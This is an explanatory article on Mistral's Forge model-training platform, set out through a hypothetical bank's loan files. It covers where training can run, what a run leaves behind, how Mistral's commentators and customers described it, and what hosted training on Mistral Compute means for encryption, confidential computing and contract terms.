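# Mistral Forge: where training runs, and what control of data it gives banks and public bodies

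## What Forge does and why the place of training matters

Mistral AI is a Paris company that builds large language models, AI systems that read and write text. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023. According to 150sec, they set it apart from most rivals by letting outsiders download and adapt its models.

Mistral's post "Introducing Forge", published on 17 March 2026, presented Forge as a system for enterprises to build AI models grounded in their own knowledge. The customer provides documents, code and records. Forge supplies the training software and the methods Mistral's scientists use to mix data from different sources, generate more of it and spread one job over many machines when they train the company's flagship models. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat that the company's older fine-tuning service, which adjusted a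 finished model with a set of worked examples, got customers only as far as a proof of concept. Mistral no longer supports that service, according to its documentation page *Text & Vision Fine-tuning*.

Many companies give a model information about their business without training it. They keep their documents in a database, and when someone asks a question, software finds the relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The documents stay outside the model, and deleting one from the database takes it out of use. Training changes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so information from a document can remain in the model after the document is deleted. Where training runs therefore matters to an organisation with confidential records. The records have to reach the machines that do the training, often in bulk, and the trained model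 is a file that anyone with access can copy.

### The stages, followed through a bank's loan files

A bank might have twenty years of closed loan files and want a model that reads a new application and drafts the credit officer's assessment. Each file holds an application form, payslips, account statements, a property valuation, the officer's notes, the decision and the repayment record. This hypothetical case is more demanding than Mistral's own example because loan files are almost entirely about individual customers. According to PYMNTS's *Mistral Forge Transforms Proprietary Knowledge Into AI Models and Agents*, the launch release proposed that financial institutions train models on compliance frameworks, risk procedures and regulatory documents, few of which would concern an individual customer.

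Mistral's product page, *Forge*, divides the work into six stages. The first is data preparation, which turns raw files into text fit for training. The bank would scan its paper files, extract the words, remove duplicates and perhaps replace names with codes. Forge can then add synthetic data, meaning examples that a model writes. These can be extra samples in the bank's own terminology, rare cases, or scenarios built around a compliance rule. A bank with forty files on failed fishing-boat loans might have a model write four hundred more. The model may base its examples on real files, so synthetic data is not necessarily anonymous.

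Pre-training uses that text in bulk to change the model's weights. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, so a 1% probability incurs a penalty of about 4.6 and a 50% probability about 0.7. The software adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process with the next batch until it has gone through the whole collection. Nobody has to label the text, so the bank can feed in entire files. The resulting model is familiar with the bank's forms and abbreviations, but it probably can't write a usable assessment yet.

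For that the bank needs post-training, which uses less data and more deliberate data. Forge offers several methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the input is pairs: an application, and the assessment that a good officer wrote for it.
- In direct preference optimization, the input is two drafts for the same application and a mark showing which one the officers preferred.
- In reinforcement learning, the model writes drafts, people or a scoring program grade them, and the software shifts the weights towards drafts that score well.

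Training may produce a full new set of weights or something much smaller. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an add-on. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might train two thin grids of 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 and add their product to the original. The two thin grids contain about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the full grid. The add-on does nothing without the original model, so a bank that receives only the add-on also needs access to that model.

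Evaluation takes a candidate model and a set of test cases and returns scores. Mistral argues that customers should measure against their own targets instead of public benchmarks, and rerun the tests whenever the data, the prompts or the model version changes. Salamanca told VentureBeat that Mistral helped one hedge fund write custom benchmarks and then trained the model to do better on them. The bank's test set would also be real customer data, because the bank would hold back a few thousand loan files from training and compare the model's drafts with what its officers wrote at the time.

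Forge also tracks versions, which Mistral calls lifecycle management. It records what changed and when across models, datasets, training runs and settings, and lets users go back to an earlier version. Auditors will like the record, but going back requires keeping old models, and often old datasets, in storage. The number of copies could grow faster once software runs the experiments. Forge has interfaces through which AI agents can launch training experiments and schedule jobs, and Salamanca said at the launch that Mistral was already testing this.

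In inference, the last stage, the model takes a new application and produces a draft assessment. Mistral offers to run inference in a private cloud, on-premises or on Mistral Compute, and the bank can choose a different location from the one used for training.

### From scratch, or from a Mistral model?

Launch coverage differed on whether Forge customers train a model from scratch or start from an existing one. The article *Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap* described custom models "trained from scratch" on an organisation's own data. BusinessGhana's *Mistral bets on build your own AI*, which carries TechCrunch's launch story, says both that Mistral enables companies to train from scratch and that customers can build on its library of open-weight models. VentureBeat also used the phrase "from scratch", then reported that Forge worked with Mistral's own models at the time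 and that support for other open models would come later.

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and has to learn everything, including grammar, from the training data. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Mistral trained its flagship, Large 4, from scratch over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. That is nearly six million GPU-hours. A customer could train a far smaller model with far less computing power, but it would still need more general text than any archive of loan files can supply.

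Mistral's wording is looser than the headlines. The launch post defines Forge by its result, a model grounded in the customer's knowledge, which doesn't specify whether training starts from scratch or from an existing model. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Mistral AI Reveals Frontier-Grade AI Models for Enterprise Workflows*, a summary of the announcement, lists pre-training on large internal datasets, followed by post-training and reinforcement learning. The product page also lists pre-training. Neither the summary nor the product page contains the phrase "from scratch", and engineers also pre-train on internal data when they continue training an existing model.

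A companion page, Mistral's *Custom model training*, gives the widest range of training, "from fine tuning to full pre-training", but the methods under its heading on knowledge all extend existing models. The page also includes an example of pre-training. HTX, the science and technology agency of Singapore's Home Team (its police and other security services), is fine-tuning existing models with Mistral's help and building its own series, Phoenix. The pre-training data for Phoenix extends well beyond one agency's files, covering Home Team and Singaporean material and ten languages spoken in the country. Mistral does not specify whether Phoenix began from random weights.

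It seems most likely that a customer with enough data and money can train a model from scratch, but that an ordinary Forge job adapts a Mistral model. For its Forge job, the telecoms company Ericsson worked with Mistral to customise Codestral, Mistral's existing coding model. The bank would almost certainly adapt a model too, taking one like Mistral Small 4, continuing its pre-training on the loan files and then post-training it on good assessments.

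This makes little difference to the privacy of the loan files, which have to be on the training machines either way, but it does mean that a licence applies. Small 4 is released under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially. Franzen reported that Mistral would publish Large 4's weights under its own custom licence instead, and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported that the download became available in late October. A bank that adapts Large 4 has to check what that licence lets it do with the result.

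### What a training run leaves behind

A training run involves at least six things that can each reveal information, though people tend to picture only the data that goes in and the model that comes out.

| Item | In the bank's case | Why it is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Forms, payslips, statements, officers' notes | Names, incomes and debts in readable form, sometimes an illness or a divorce |
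| Cleaned data | One large text collection, with synthetic cases mixed in | Easier to search and copy than the originals; a job, a village and a loan amount can identify someone without a name |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the half-trained model, which the software saves at intervals | Each is a model that has already absorbed some of the files |
| Logs | Settings, penalty scores, error messages, records of who ran what | An error message can include the text that caused the error |
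| Evaluation results | Test applications, the model's drafts, the scores | Real customers' cases, next to a list of the model's weak points |
| Final weights | The finished model, or a LoRA add-on | The bank's lending judgement in one file, and possibly fragments of the text behind it |

Long training runs can crash, so the software periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, and resumes from the latest one. Checkpoints can be stored away from the processors, so a bank that asks only where the GPUs are won't find out where its checkpoints are kept. *Continue from checkpoint*, a documentation page from Anyscale, which sells software for running AI jobs across many machines, lists three places from which a fine-tuning run can load its starting weights: the local cluster, a cloud storage bucket, or a repository on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

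The finished model is not hard to carry off either. Mistral Small 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few specialised parts of itself for each piece of work. Any one query uses only 6 billion of its 119 billion weights, but the file has to contain them all. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the file is 238 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

### Three places to train, and four meanings of control

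Salamanca named three places where Forge training can run. The first is Mistral's own clusters, which means the bank's data goes to machines that Mistral runs. The second is Mistral Compute, Mistral's European GPU cloud, where the bank rents capacity as bare servers or with more of the work done for it. The third is on-premises, in the bank's own data centre, so the loan files stay where they are. Lacroix told TechCrunch that Mistral advises on infrastructure but the customer decides.

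Salamanca's list of training locations does not include a private cloud account, which the bank would rent from a cloud company and administer itself. Mistral's home page, *#1 in Sovereign AI*, does include it among the places where customers can run a model.

Mistral uses the word "control" for several different things. Salamanca told VentureBeat that when customers train on their own clusters, "we don't see anything of it", and the data is "completely under their control". The home page offers models "you own and control". By August 2026, Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* was applying the idea to the choice of models, where they run, the computing capacity behind them and the value that builds up from using them. A bank can have one of these kinds of control without the others. The loan files raise four questions that are best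 considered separately.

Contracts use the term "data residency" for the geographic location where data is stored. If the files are on a disk in Lyon, the data resides in France, but residency establishes nothing beyond that location.

Whoever administers a server can often read the data on it, even if someone else owns that data. The administrators of the disk in Lyon might work for the bank, for Mistral, or for a hosting company that the bank has never dealt with. Mistral promises "strict data isolation" on the Forge page, but those words could describe a locked room at the bank or a partition on a shared cluster.

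How well data is protected depends partly on which countries' laws apply to the operator, because some states can order a company under their jurisdiction to hand over data that it keeps abroad. An American firm's data centre in Lyon and a French firm's data centre next door may therefore offer different protection, even if their hardware is identical. Moving the files in-house does not always solve the problem, because a bank with a branch in New York is itself within reach of American courts.

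Where training runs affects who holds the weights of the finished model and its checkpoints. When the run ends, the bank may have the only copy, it may have downloaded one while another stays on the operator's storage, or it may have no copy and only the right to send queries. On-premises training gives the bank the first copy. When training runs on machines that Mistral operates, the contract has to settle who gets the model, who deletes the checkpoints, and when.

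## Why commentators recommended Forge to banks and public bodies

When Mistral launched Forge, its chief revenue officer, Marjorie Janiewicz, said the main buyers would be governments that want models suited to their own culture, financial institutions with strict compliance duties, and manufacturers. The journalists and analysts who wrote about Forge in the following weeks named much the same sectors, and many of their reasons match those Elisa Salamanca gave VentureBeat in an interview before the launch.

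Commentators who recommended Forge repeatedly made four claims: Mistral never sees the data that customers use for training on their own infrastructure, training locally makes it easier to comply with local law, nobody else can change a model that the customer owns, and rivals can't offer the same. The claims come from different people, and some are stronger than others.

### Who claimed what

Salamanca promised that Mistral sees nothing if customers train on their own clusters. She told VentureBeat that competitors make customers upload their data and then work inside a black box. 150sec wrote that companies using Forge keep sensitive knowledge in their own infrastructure and need not transfer proprietary data to external providers. It omitted Salamanca's condition, although the claim is true only of on-premises training.

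Mistral staff may be present even in the bank's own data centre. The company sells the services of "forward-deployed scientists", researchers who work alongside the customer's team, and Salamanca presented them as something no competitor offered with a training platform. A scientist investigating why a model misreads payslips will usually want to look at some of them. When Mistral built a model with DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's largest defence research organisation, both teams worked in a shared development environment, according to Mistral's *Building sovereign defense AI*. Salamanca's promise probably holds for Mistral's servers, but whether it holds for its staff depends on which data the customer lets them open.

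The legal claim came mostly from analysts. In *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?*, for the research firm Futurum, Patience (2026) summed up the offer as training on your own data, in your own jurisdiction, with a non-US vendor. He called this compelling for finance, healthcare and defence in the EU. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research similarly told CIO magazine, in *Mistral launches Forge to help enterprises build their own AI models* (2026), that frontier models fine-tuned for sectors like finance and healthcare don't offer the sovereignty these customers want, and that Mistral is trying to fix that.

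Neither analyst named a law, or a duty that local training would discharge. What they offer is a reasonable expectation that fewer foreign companies in the chain will mean fewer legal problems. Patience also thought sovereignty "necessary" but not sufficient, and said Mistral still had to prove that Forge gives better accuracy than a fine-tuned GPT or Gemini model at a similar or lower cost. (Futurum discloses that it does or has done research and advisory work for many technology companies, including ones in the article.)

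On ownership, Salamanca described young internet companies that had built products on closed models, which they could reach only through the supplier's service. Their production systems crashed when the supplier released a new version that gave longer answers. TechCrunch's launch report, which BusinessGhana republished, added the risk that a supplier retires a model. The worry had grown by October, when Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral was pitching Large 4 to businesses afraid of losing access to closed AI.

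This is a good reason to hold a model's weights, but it doesn't justify training, because a bank that downloaded Mistral Small 4 and never changed it would be just as safe from surprise updates. Forge also makes customers dependent on Mistral. At launch it worked only with Mistral's models, and customers who train on their own GPUs pay Mistral a licence fee for the platform. A bank that fell out with Mistral could keep running its model, but it might have to rebuild the tools it uses to retrain it.

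Salamanca said the big cloud companies fall short because their customisation tools run only in the cloud and their simplified interfaces give too little control for serious training. Patience, by contrast, said that OpenAI, Google and Amazon all isolate customers' data to some degree, and that Amazon had announced a service with much the same aim, Nova Forge, in 2025. But isolating data in a provider's cloud doesn't help a customer who refuses to use the cloud at all, so Salamanca's point about on-premises training still holds.

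### What banks and governments would use it for

Mistral's launch announcement proposed training models on compliance and risk documents for finance, and on languages, legal frameworks and administrative procedures for government. *Build AI models that know your enterprise*, the current product page, adds quantitative research, in which a model trained on a firm's trading signals, research archives and execution data would suggest new hypotheses and plan experiments to test them. Tulika Sheel, a senior vice president at Kadence International, gave CIO an overlapping list of uses: compliance-heavy industries, multilingual settings, and specialised work such as legal or financial analysis, where a generic model with retrieval may lack nuance and consistency.

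The privacy argument applies more strongly to customer records and trading secrets than to statutes and regulators' rules, which are public. Rules also change, and a team that has trained a model on an old rule has to retrain it or put the new rule in the prompt and hope the model follows it.

Languages are a better candidate for training. Grammar and idiom change slowly, and a model can't learn Tamil by looking up one passage at a time. The same is true of the in-house programming languages that some trading firms use and keep secret.

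### What the first customers got

Forge's launch partners were ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines and an investor in Mistral; Ericsson; the European Space Agency; the Italian consultancy Reply; and two Singaporean agencies, DSO and HTX. Three of the six are public bodies and none is a bank. Mistral's customer page, *Bringing customers to the frontier*, lists 42 customer stories, eight of them under financial services, but the summaries mention Forge only for DSO and HTX, so a bank can't use them to find a peer to ask about Forge. Banks and funds may well be training models without announcing it.

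Salamanca illustrated the demand with three projects, and the evidence for each is thin.

Ericsson's customised Codestral was meant to translate old code written in an internal language. Salamanca said it turned a year-long manual migration, for which each engineer needed six months of training, into something faster and easier to scale. Ericsson claimed less in its February 2026 announcement. It said it was a design partner for Mistral's customisation platform, meaning a customer that helps shape the product, and listed code translation among the intended uses. In May, Mistral's *Ericsson applies advanced, customized AI to make networks smarter and more efficient* (2026) still described translation as a target of the initial work. Neither company reported the number of lines translated, the error rate or the time saved.

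In the manuscript project, Mistral made a model that fills gaps in a public institution's damaged ancient texts. Salamanca didn't name the institution, but it is probably the Austrian Academy of Sciences, which announced a model for Ancient Greek called Apollo two days after Forge's launch, with Mistral and Reply as partners (Austrian Academy of Sciences, 2026). Salamanca said researchers were already using the manuscript model and publishing faster. Anna Dolganov, the papyrologist who leads Apollo, was more careful. Eleven days before Forge's launch, she billed her talk, *A multimodal LLM for Ancient Greek* (Dolganov, 2026), as a preliminary report. In June, in the Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AI cracks the code of papyrus* (2026), she said that Apollo, trained on 600 million words, could search the Greek texts and suggest missing words.

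Mistral (2026) claimed in a headline statistic that more than a million unread papyri are "now accessible through AI". According to the Austrian Academy of Sciences' project page, *Decoding Antiquity*, the model that would transcribe them is the next step in a project that runs until October 2028. Mistral also promised restoration in "hours, not years" but gave no accuracy figure.

Salamanca said that existing models had failed because they had never seen such data. She is probably right about off-the-shelf models, but that doesn't show how much training the job needs. The earlier *Instruct-Tuning Pretrained Causal Language Models for Ancient Greek Papyrology and Epigraphy* (2024) reports error rates for a small open model fine-tuned with a plain instruction template to date, locate and restore Greek papyri and inscriptions. Whatever Apollo achieves, a bank can't learn much from it about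 confidentiality, because the papyri are some two thousand years old and aren't secret.

The example closest to banking is the unnamed hedge fund for which Mistral trained a model against custom benchmarks. Salamanca said the model gave the fund "the competitive edge that was needed", but she gave no scores. Good results on a test the model was trained for would be fairly weak evidence of its quality, and nobody outside the fund can know whether it led to better trades. The fund was also protecting its own secrets, whereas a bank with loan files has to protect borrowers' information and answer to both borrowers and regulators.

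### The one set of published scores

Measured results have come from HTX, which built its Phoenix models with Forge, according to Mistral's *Mission‑focused AI* (2026). That work began in March 2025, a year before Forge went on sale. Mistral also reports leading results for DSO's model on Southeast Asian language tests, but gives no figures. The DSO model was built with development software that Mistral "later integrated into Forge". Both projects are therefore evidence about Mistral's methods and scientists more than about the product a bank would license today.

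*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (Ray, Jawad, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by a joint team from HTX and Mistral, does give figures. The team continued pre-training an existing model, Mistral Medium 3.1, on a trillion tokens of text and images, much of it from Singapore and the region. They then trained it on long documents, post-trained it on local law, policy and culture, and compared it with open-weight models from other companies. The scores below are percentages on the first attempt, with no worked examples in the prompt.

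| Test | Phoenix | Best other model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore law | 86.4 | 61.4 |
| Singapore government policy | 92.7 | 80.1 |
| Public-safety terms and knowledge | 90.8 | 88.9 |
| Images of local places and culture | 75.1 | 67.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 76.5 | 87.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 86.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 50.0 | 95.6 |

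Phoenix's lead in Singapore law is large, and it is the kind of gain Mistral promises governments. Its lead in public-safety terms is under two points. Phoenix trails badly on general skills, though the training may not be the cause. The team's main comparison leaves out the original Mistral Medium 3.1, so readers can't tell whether Phoenix got worse at mathematics during training or was already weak at it.

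The team did isolate the effect of one stage, post-training on about 22 billion tokens of local material, which raised the law score from 76.7% to 86.4% and the policy score from 83.7% to 92.7%. That is encouraging for a bank, because its own files could never supply enough text for the earlier stages. A bank with 200,000 closed loans at 10,000 tokens each would have two billion tokens, a five-hundredth of what Phoenix was trained on in continued pre-training but about a tenth of what was used to add the local knowledge.

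Phoenix did less well on a harder test, scoring 0.619 on open-ended questions that the team generated to check the accuracy of answers about Singapore's statutes. Ray and colleagues say this is well above the scores of comparable open models. A public body would still need to check the answers before sending them out.

### Whether retrieval would do

Commentators disagreed most about whether an organisation needs to train a model at all. The scores can't settle this, because none of the models compared could look anything up.

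Most of the doubts were practical. eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* (2026) predicted that the pitch would appeal to tightly regulated companies, but cited a Computerworld report in which analysts expected limited adoption in the near term. Sheel told CIO that building models from scratch would be realistic only for a few large enterprises with AI talent, big budgets and unusual data. Most others would do better with fine-tuning and retrieval, which cost less. Faisal Kawoosa, chief analyst at Techarc, expected companies to experiment but predicted no serious deployments for at least two years. HTX already looks like an exception, since Mistral reports that the agency has deployed Phoenix on its own infrastructure, but HTX had a year's head start.

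Patience's doubt was about data. In a Futurum survey from the first half of 2026, 42% of respondents spent more than half their time maintaining and organising data instead of using it. A bank in that position has loan files in several archives, in formats left over from successive mergers, rather than one clean archive to train on.

Mistral responds by selling help from its scientists, who supply the skills, and data tools that prepare the text. Patience accepted that the tools make it easier to start, but said they leave data governance unsolved. A bank can use software to remove duplicates from twenty years of loan files, but it must still decide which customers' files it may use. Gartner's *Mistral Forge Matters, but Complete Control Over Models Comes at a Cost* (2026) warned that customers would also have to manage the model over its life, govern it and find people to do both. That work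 is likely to be heaviest for customers who train on their own machines, the only customers to whom Salamanca's privacy promise applies.

The objection about retrieval is more serious, because more money wouldn't answer it. According to Patience, companies dislike retrieval because its errors level off instead of disappearing, its responses are slow, and its upkeep grows with the document collection. Yet he concluded that most organisations need only a sufficiently accurate model with reliable access to their own context. He thought the ones that need full custom training work in fields such as drug research, chip design, specialised legal analysis and classified defence. He didn't list banks there, although he had named financial services among the sectors for which Mistral's sovereignty offer was compelling. Shah disagreed about accuracy and told CIO that fully customised models can give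 more accurate and relevant answers than retrieval.

Salamanca conceded to VentureBeat that existing models "can get you very far", but said competitors can use them too, so a company that wants an advantage has to build on what only it knows. VentureBeat asked whether a company could simply connect a leading model to its systems through an MCP server, a standard connector that lets a model use outside tools and data. She replied that some customers had problems no MCP server would ever solve, and that even software agents need training to reason the way a particular business requires.

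Other companies' experience partly supports her view. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, described C3 AI, a business software company whose proprietary framework, the Type System, is absent from public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of C3's internal coding tests, because they could find the documentation and still not know how to work with the system. Agents and tools raised leading models to about 60%, but each response then took around two minutes. These figures come from C3's own explanation of why it fine-tunes, so the company had an interest in justifying that choice. Lorica also reported that Thomson Reuters tried light fine-tuning with LoRA, which improved the targeted tasks but damaged other abilities, and that the company now continues the pre-training of an open-weight model on its own data.

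C3's framework resembles Ericsson's internal language and a hedge fund's private code much more than it resembles a compliance manual, which is in ordinary prose and usually has the answer in one paragraph. The bank could probably use retrieval to answer questions about its lending policy. It would have a stronger reason to train a model on how good credit officers weigh a shaky payslip against a long repayment record, because that judgement is spread over thousands of files.

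An agency can use retrieval on an air-gapped network by putting a copy of the statute book there for the model to search. Secure networks therefore complicate the choice between training and retrieval less than Mistral suggests in its account of HTX, where it argues that essential knowledge must be in the weights because the agency's air-gapped machines have no web search. Ray and colleagues make the narrower and more convincing argument that a model should know the law well even when it has retrieval, to reduce invented answers.

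A useful comparison would put the same questions to a Forge-trained model and to a leading general model with access to the customer's documents. In March, Patience asked whether Mistral would publish such a comparison within two quarters. That period ended in September, and Mistral's accounts of its work with HTX, DSO and the Austrian Academy don't include one. Mistral's latest specialised model, announced in December as part of a "Forged models" family, predicts how a car's structure deforms in a frontal crash. Mistral says ten leading companies in the car, aerospace, semiconductor and manufacturing industries chose it for engineering AI in 2026.

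## Training on machines that Mistral operates

A bank that owns no GPUs can send its loan files to Mistral and train a model there. Salamanca named two options, Mistral's own clusters and Mistral Compute, but Mistral's public documents don't make the difference clear. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* describes Compute as the company's "dedicated infrastructure offering" and doesn't describe the clusters. Mistral AI's home page doesn't distinguish between the two, and seems to cover both with the phrase "our cloud".

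The difference is probably that Mistral runs the job itself on its own clusters and hands over the result, while a Compute customer rents machines and can run the job with its own engineers. Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025), the post that launched the cloud, fits this reading because it says Mistral built a platform to train its own models and then opened it to customers. Both options may therefore use the same racks, with different people in charge.

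Mistral's compute product page listed three tiers earlier in 2026, according to a copy shared by the Hacker News user couAUIA in *Mistral Compute?*. With bare servers, the bank installs and administers its own software. With managed clusters, Mistral runs the scheduling software that assigns jobs to machines. With the top tier, Private AI Studio, Mistral runs nearly everything and the bank uses finished tools. A bank on bare servers can keep Mistral's administrators out of the operating system, but they still have access to the hardware and the network. On the other two tiers, Mistral's administrators would normally be able to open the bank's files.

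The same version of the page advertised a training suite with LoRA, full fine-tuning and continued pre-training on more than 100 billion tokens; the bank's archive has about two billion. The technical documentation is much less detailed. In late November 2026, the index of Mistral AI's developer site had no entry for Forge or Compute in its sections on administration, inference, models and Studio.

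### What Compute has running, and what it plans

Mistral approved its Compute cloud project in April 2025 and announced it that June in Paris, according to the timeline in Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*. The company named ten launch partners, including BNP Paribas, the state railway SNCF and the defence company Thales, and promised tens of thousands of GPUs. The first racks of Nvidia GB200 chips arrived in July and the newer GB300 in December. By February 2026 the GB200s were doing production work, and in March Mistral took on its first outside customers. Forge went on sale the same month, so when the first Forge customers chose Compute, it had almost no record of serving outside customers, compared with about nine months now.

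At the end of March, Mistral borrowed $830 million, about €722 million. Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA*, reported that the loan would pay for the GPUs in Mistral's data centre near Paris. CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* gave the site's capacity as 44 megawatts and its opening date as the second quarter of 2026. The seven lenders included BNP Paribas and HSBC. BNP Paribas is therefore both a creditor and a launch partner of Compute, so its support is weaker evidence of what a bank with no stake would decide. In September, Mistral raised €3 billion in equity at a valuation above €21 billion, according to FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026).

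The larger figures in Mistral's publicity are targets. European Business Magazine (2026) reported a commitment to 200 megawatts across Europe by 2027. Part of that should come from Sweden, where Mistral is working with the operator EcoDataCenter. The Swedish site is in Borlänge and is due to open in 2027, according to Rallies' *Microsoft-Backed Mistral Allocates €1.2 Billion for Swedish AI Data Center*. Mistral also wants 1 gigawatt in the EU by 2030, of which the Paris site at full capacity would be 4.4%. The 1-gigawatt target is the only capacity figure on the current Compute page, which doesn't give the number of megawatts or GPUs in service today. In August, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that almost none of the planned gigawatt existed.

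Mistral is financing the expansion partly by selling European Compute Units. Buyers commit money now for several years of access to capacity that Mistral will build later, and can spend the units on any Compute product. According to Stanciuc, Lacroix said the commitments last around five years with no early exit. The first five buyers were ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. ASML also led Mistral's 2025 funding round, so its order partly supports its own investment. A bank that retrains a loan model once a year has little use for a five-year commitment, and it may also have to show its regulator that it can leave a supplier.

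Mistral probably has enough GPUs for a bank's training, since 4,000 were enough to train Large 4, but the bank might have to compete for them. In July Microsoft signed a multibillion-dollar deal to use Mistral's European GPUs for its own cloud and AI services (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral*, 2026). The press release, carried by AAP, describes thousands of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs on "a shared platform" for training and inference. A bank would want to know whether "shared" means that customers use the same racks or separate racks in the same data centre.

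Mistral may not own the buildings. Vucense (2026) reported that the French company Eclairion owns the Paris site, and that Mistral had until then relied on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and CoreWeave for GPUs. Vucense is a minor outlet and the claim needs checking, but the phrase "own clusters" may include rented machines. If Mistral still rents some of the machines it trains on, a third company's administrators may be able to access them.

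### The loan files in a hosted run

**Upload.** Mistral AI's *Text Fine-tuning* gives examples from Mistral's old fine-tuning service, in which the customer's program sent a formatted training file to Mistral with a single command. A bank could limit what it sends to Forge by preparing the data on its own machines. Two billion tokens of cleaned text take up roughly 8 gigabytes, while the scanned originals would take up far more and reveal more.

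Mistral says it protects this traffic through network isolation, using a method called EVPN-VXLAN. Many customers' data can travel over the same cables. The network equipment labels each packet with the number of a virtual network and delivers it only to machines on that network, so another customer's server can't see the bank's traffic. The method doesn't encrypt the traffic by itself, and the people who configure the network can change which machines belong to each virtual network.

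The page couAUIA shared also included a promise of "end-to-end encryption". In a messaging app, this means only the sender and recipient can read a message. In a hosted training run, Mistral's cluster is one of the two ends, so this encryption would not by itself prevent Mistral from reading the data.

Mistral encrypts stored data with AES-256, a standard cipher with 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, too many to guess. A thief who removes a drive can't read the data on it, and neither can a technician employed by the building's owner. But the storage system decrypts files for any program with permission to open them, including the training software and, usually, an administrator's tools.

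Customers can supply their own encryption key, but how much this helps depends on where the key is stored. Earlier in 2026 Mistral advertised "optional customer-held keys", which suggests that the key stays in the bank's own system and Mistral's machines must request it. The current page lists "BYOK" ("bring your own key"), and in many such schemes the customer creates a key and then deposits it with the provider. The new wording may describe the same service. Under either arrangement, the bank can withdraw the key to cut off access to the stored files, but Mistral's machines need to use the key while a job runs.

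A server has to decrypt a document, such as a payslip, before it can train a model on it. The training software turns the text into a list of token numbers, looks up a row of values for each token and multiplies those rows by the model's weights. The same arithmetic on well-encrypted text would produce noise. Once decrypted, the payslip is readable in the memory of the server and the GPU. Someone with full administrative rights on that server can copy the memory, or change the training program so that it saves the text it reads.

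Mistral offers access roles and audit trails at this stage. The roles carry over to the cluster's job accounts, so the bank can let only its data scientists start a run. The roles govern the bank's users, but whether they also restrict Mistral's staff depends on Mistral's internal rules, which its Compute page doesn't describe. An audit trail records who did what, which may deter misuse by an employee and will help an investigator, provided the people under investigation couldn't edit it. Mistral also uses its own models to help repair faults in the cluster automatically, so the bank should ask which logs those models read.

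A checkpoint, the saved state from which a training run can resume, contains more than the weights. The training software also saves running averages that it uses to decide the size of each adjustment, and with a common method the total is about 14 bytes per weight. A full checkpoint of Mistral Small 4 would be about 1.7 terabytes, seven times the size of the finished model, and a long run produces many of them. Encryption at rest and access roles presumably apply to checkpoints too. The training suite on the earlier page could also move a model from experiment to live service at the push of a button, which puts another copy of the weights on another system.

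On its Compute page, Mistral promises a "defined data wiping protocol" but doesn't describe it, so the bank has to ask when wiping happens and whether it covers backups and logs. If every copy of the data is on disks encrypted with the bank's key, destroying the key makes them all unreadable at once, including any that Mistral has forgotten. Destroying the key doesn't affect any copy that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere.

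### Hiding data from the operator

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while it is in memory. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine with a key that never leaves the chip, so an administrator who copies that memory gets scrambled data. A GPU in confidential mode blocks outside attempts to read its memory and exchanges only encrypted data with the processor.

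The customer also needs proof that these protections are on. In a process called attestation, the chips measure their own software and settings when the machine starts, and sign the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The bank checks the signature and compares the measurements with approved values before releasing the key that decrypts its loan files. The bank then no longer has to trust Mistral's administrators, but it must trust the chip makers and the software inside the protected machine, much of which comes from Mistral when the bank uses Forge. A training program could still send data out over the network from inside a protected machine, so the bank would have to inspect the program or block its connections.

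This protection slows the work, because the chips must encrypt data on the way out and decrypt it on the way in. A model that answers questions on a single GPU sends little data across that boundary and usually loses little speed. Training across many GPUs is harder to keep fast, because the GPUs must combine their corrections to the weights after each batch. For Small 4, the corrections could be as large as the finished model, 238 gigabytes, at every step. A LoRA add-on with 1% as many numbers would need about 2.4 gigabytes. Nvidia's recent chips can encrypt the links between GPUs in hardware, which reduces the slowdown, but a bank should still ask for a measurement on its own kind of job and the machines it would rent.

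Mistral doesn't list confidential computing among the security features on its current Compute page, and didn't on the version that couAUIA shared. The feature needs support from the main processor as well as the GPU and has to be switched on, so the GPU model alone doesn't show whether a bank would have it. Unless Mistral agrees to provide it and lets the bank verify the attestation, the bank should assume that Mistral's administrators could technically read its files during training, and that only the contract and Mistral's internal discipline stop them.

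### What the standard contract allows

Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) contains the company's standard terms for personal data. They cover the products a customer buys under its main agreement and don't mention Forge by name. A large bank would negotiate its own version, probably starting from these terms.

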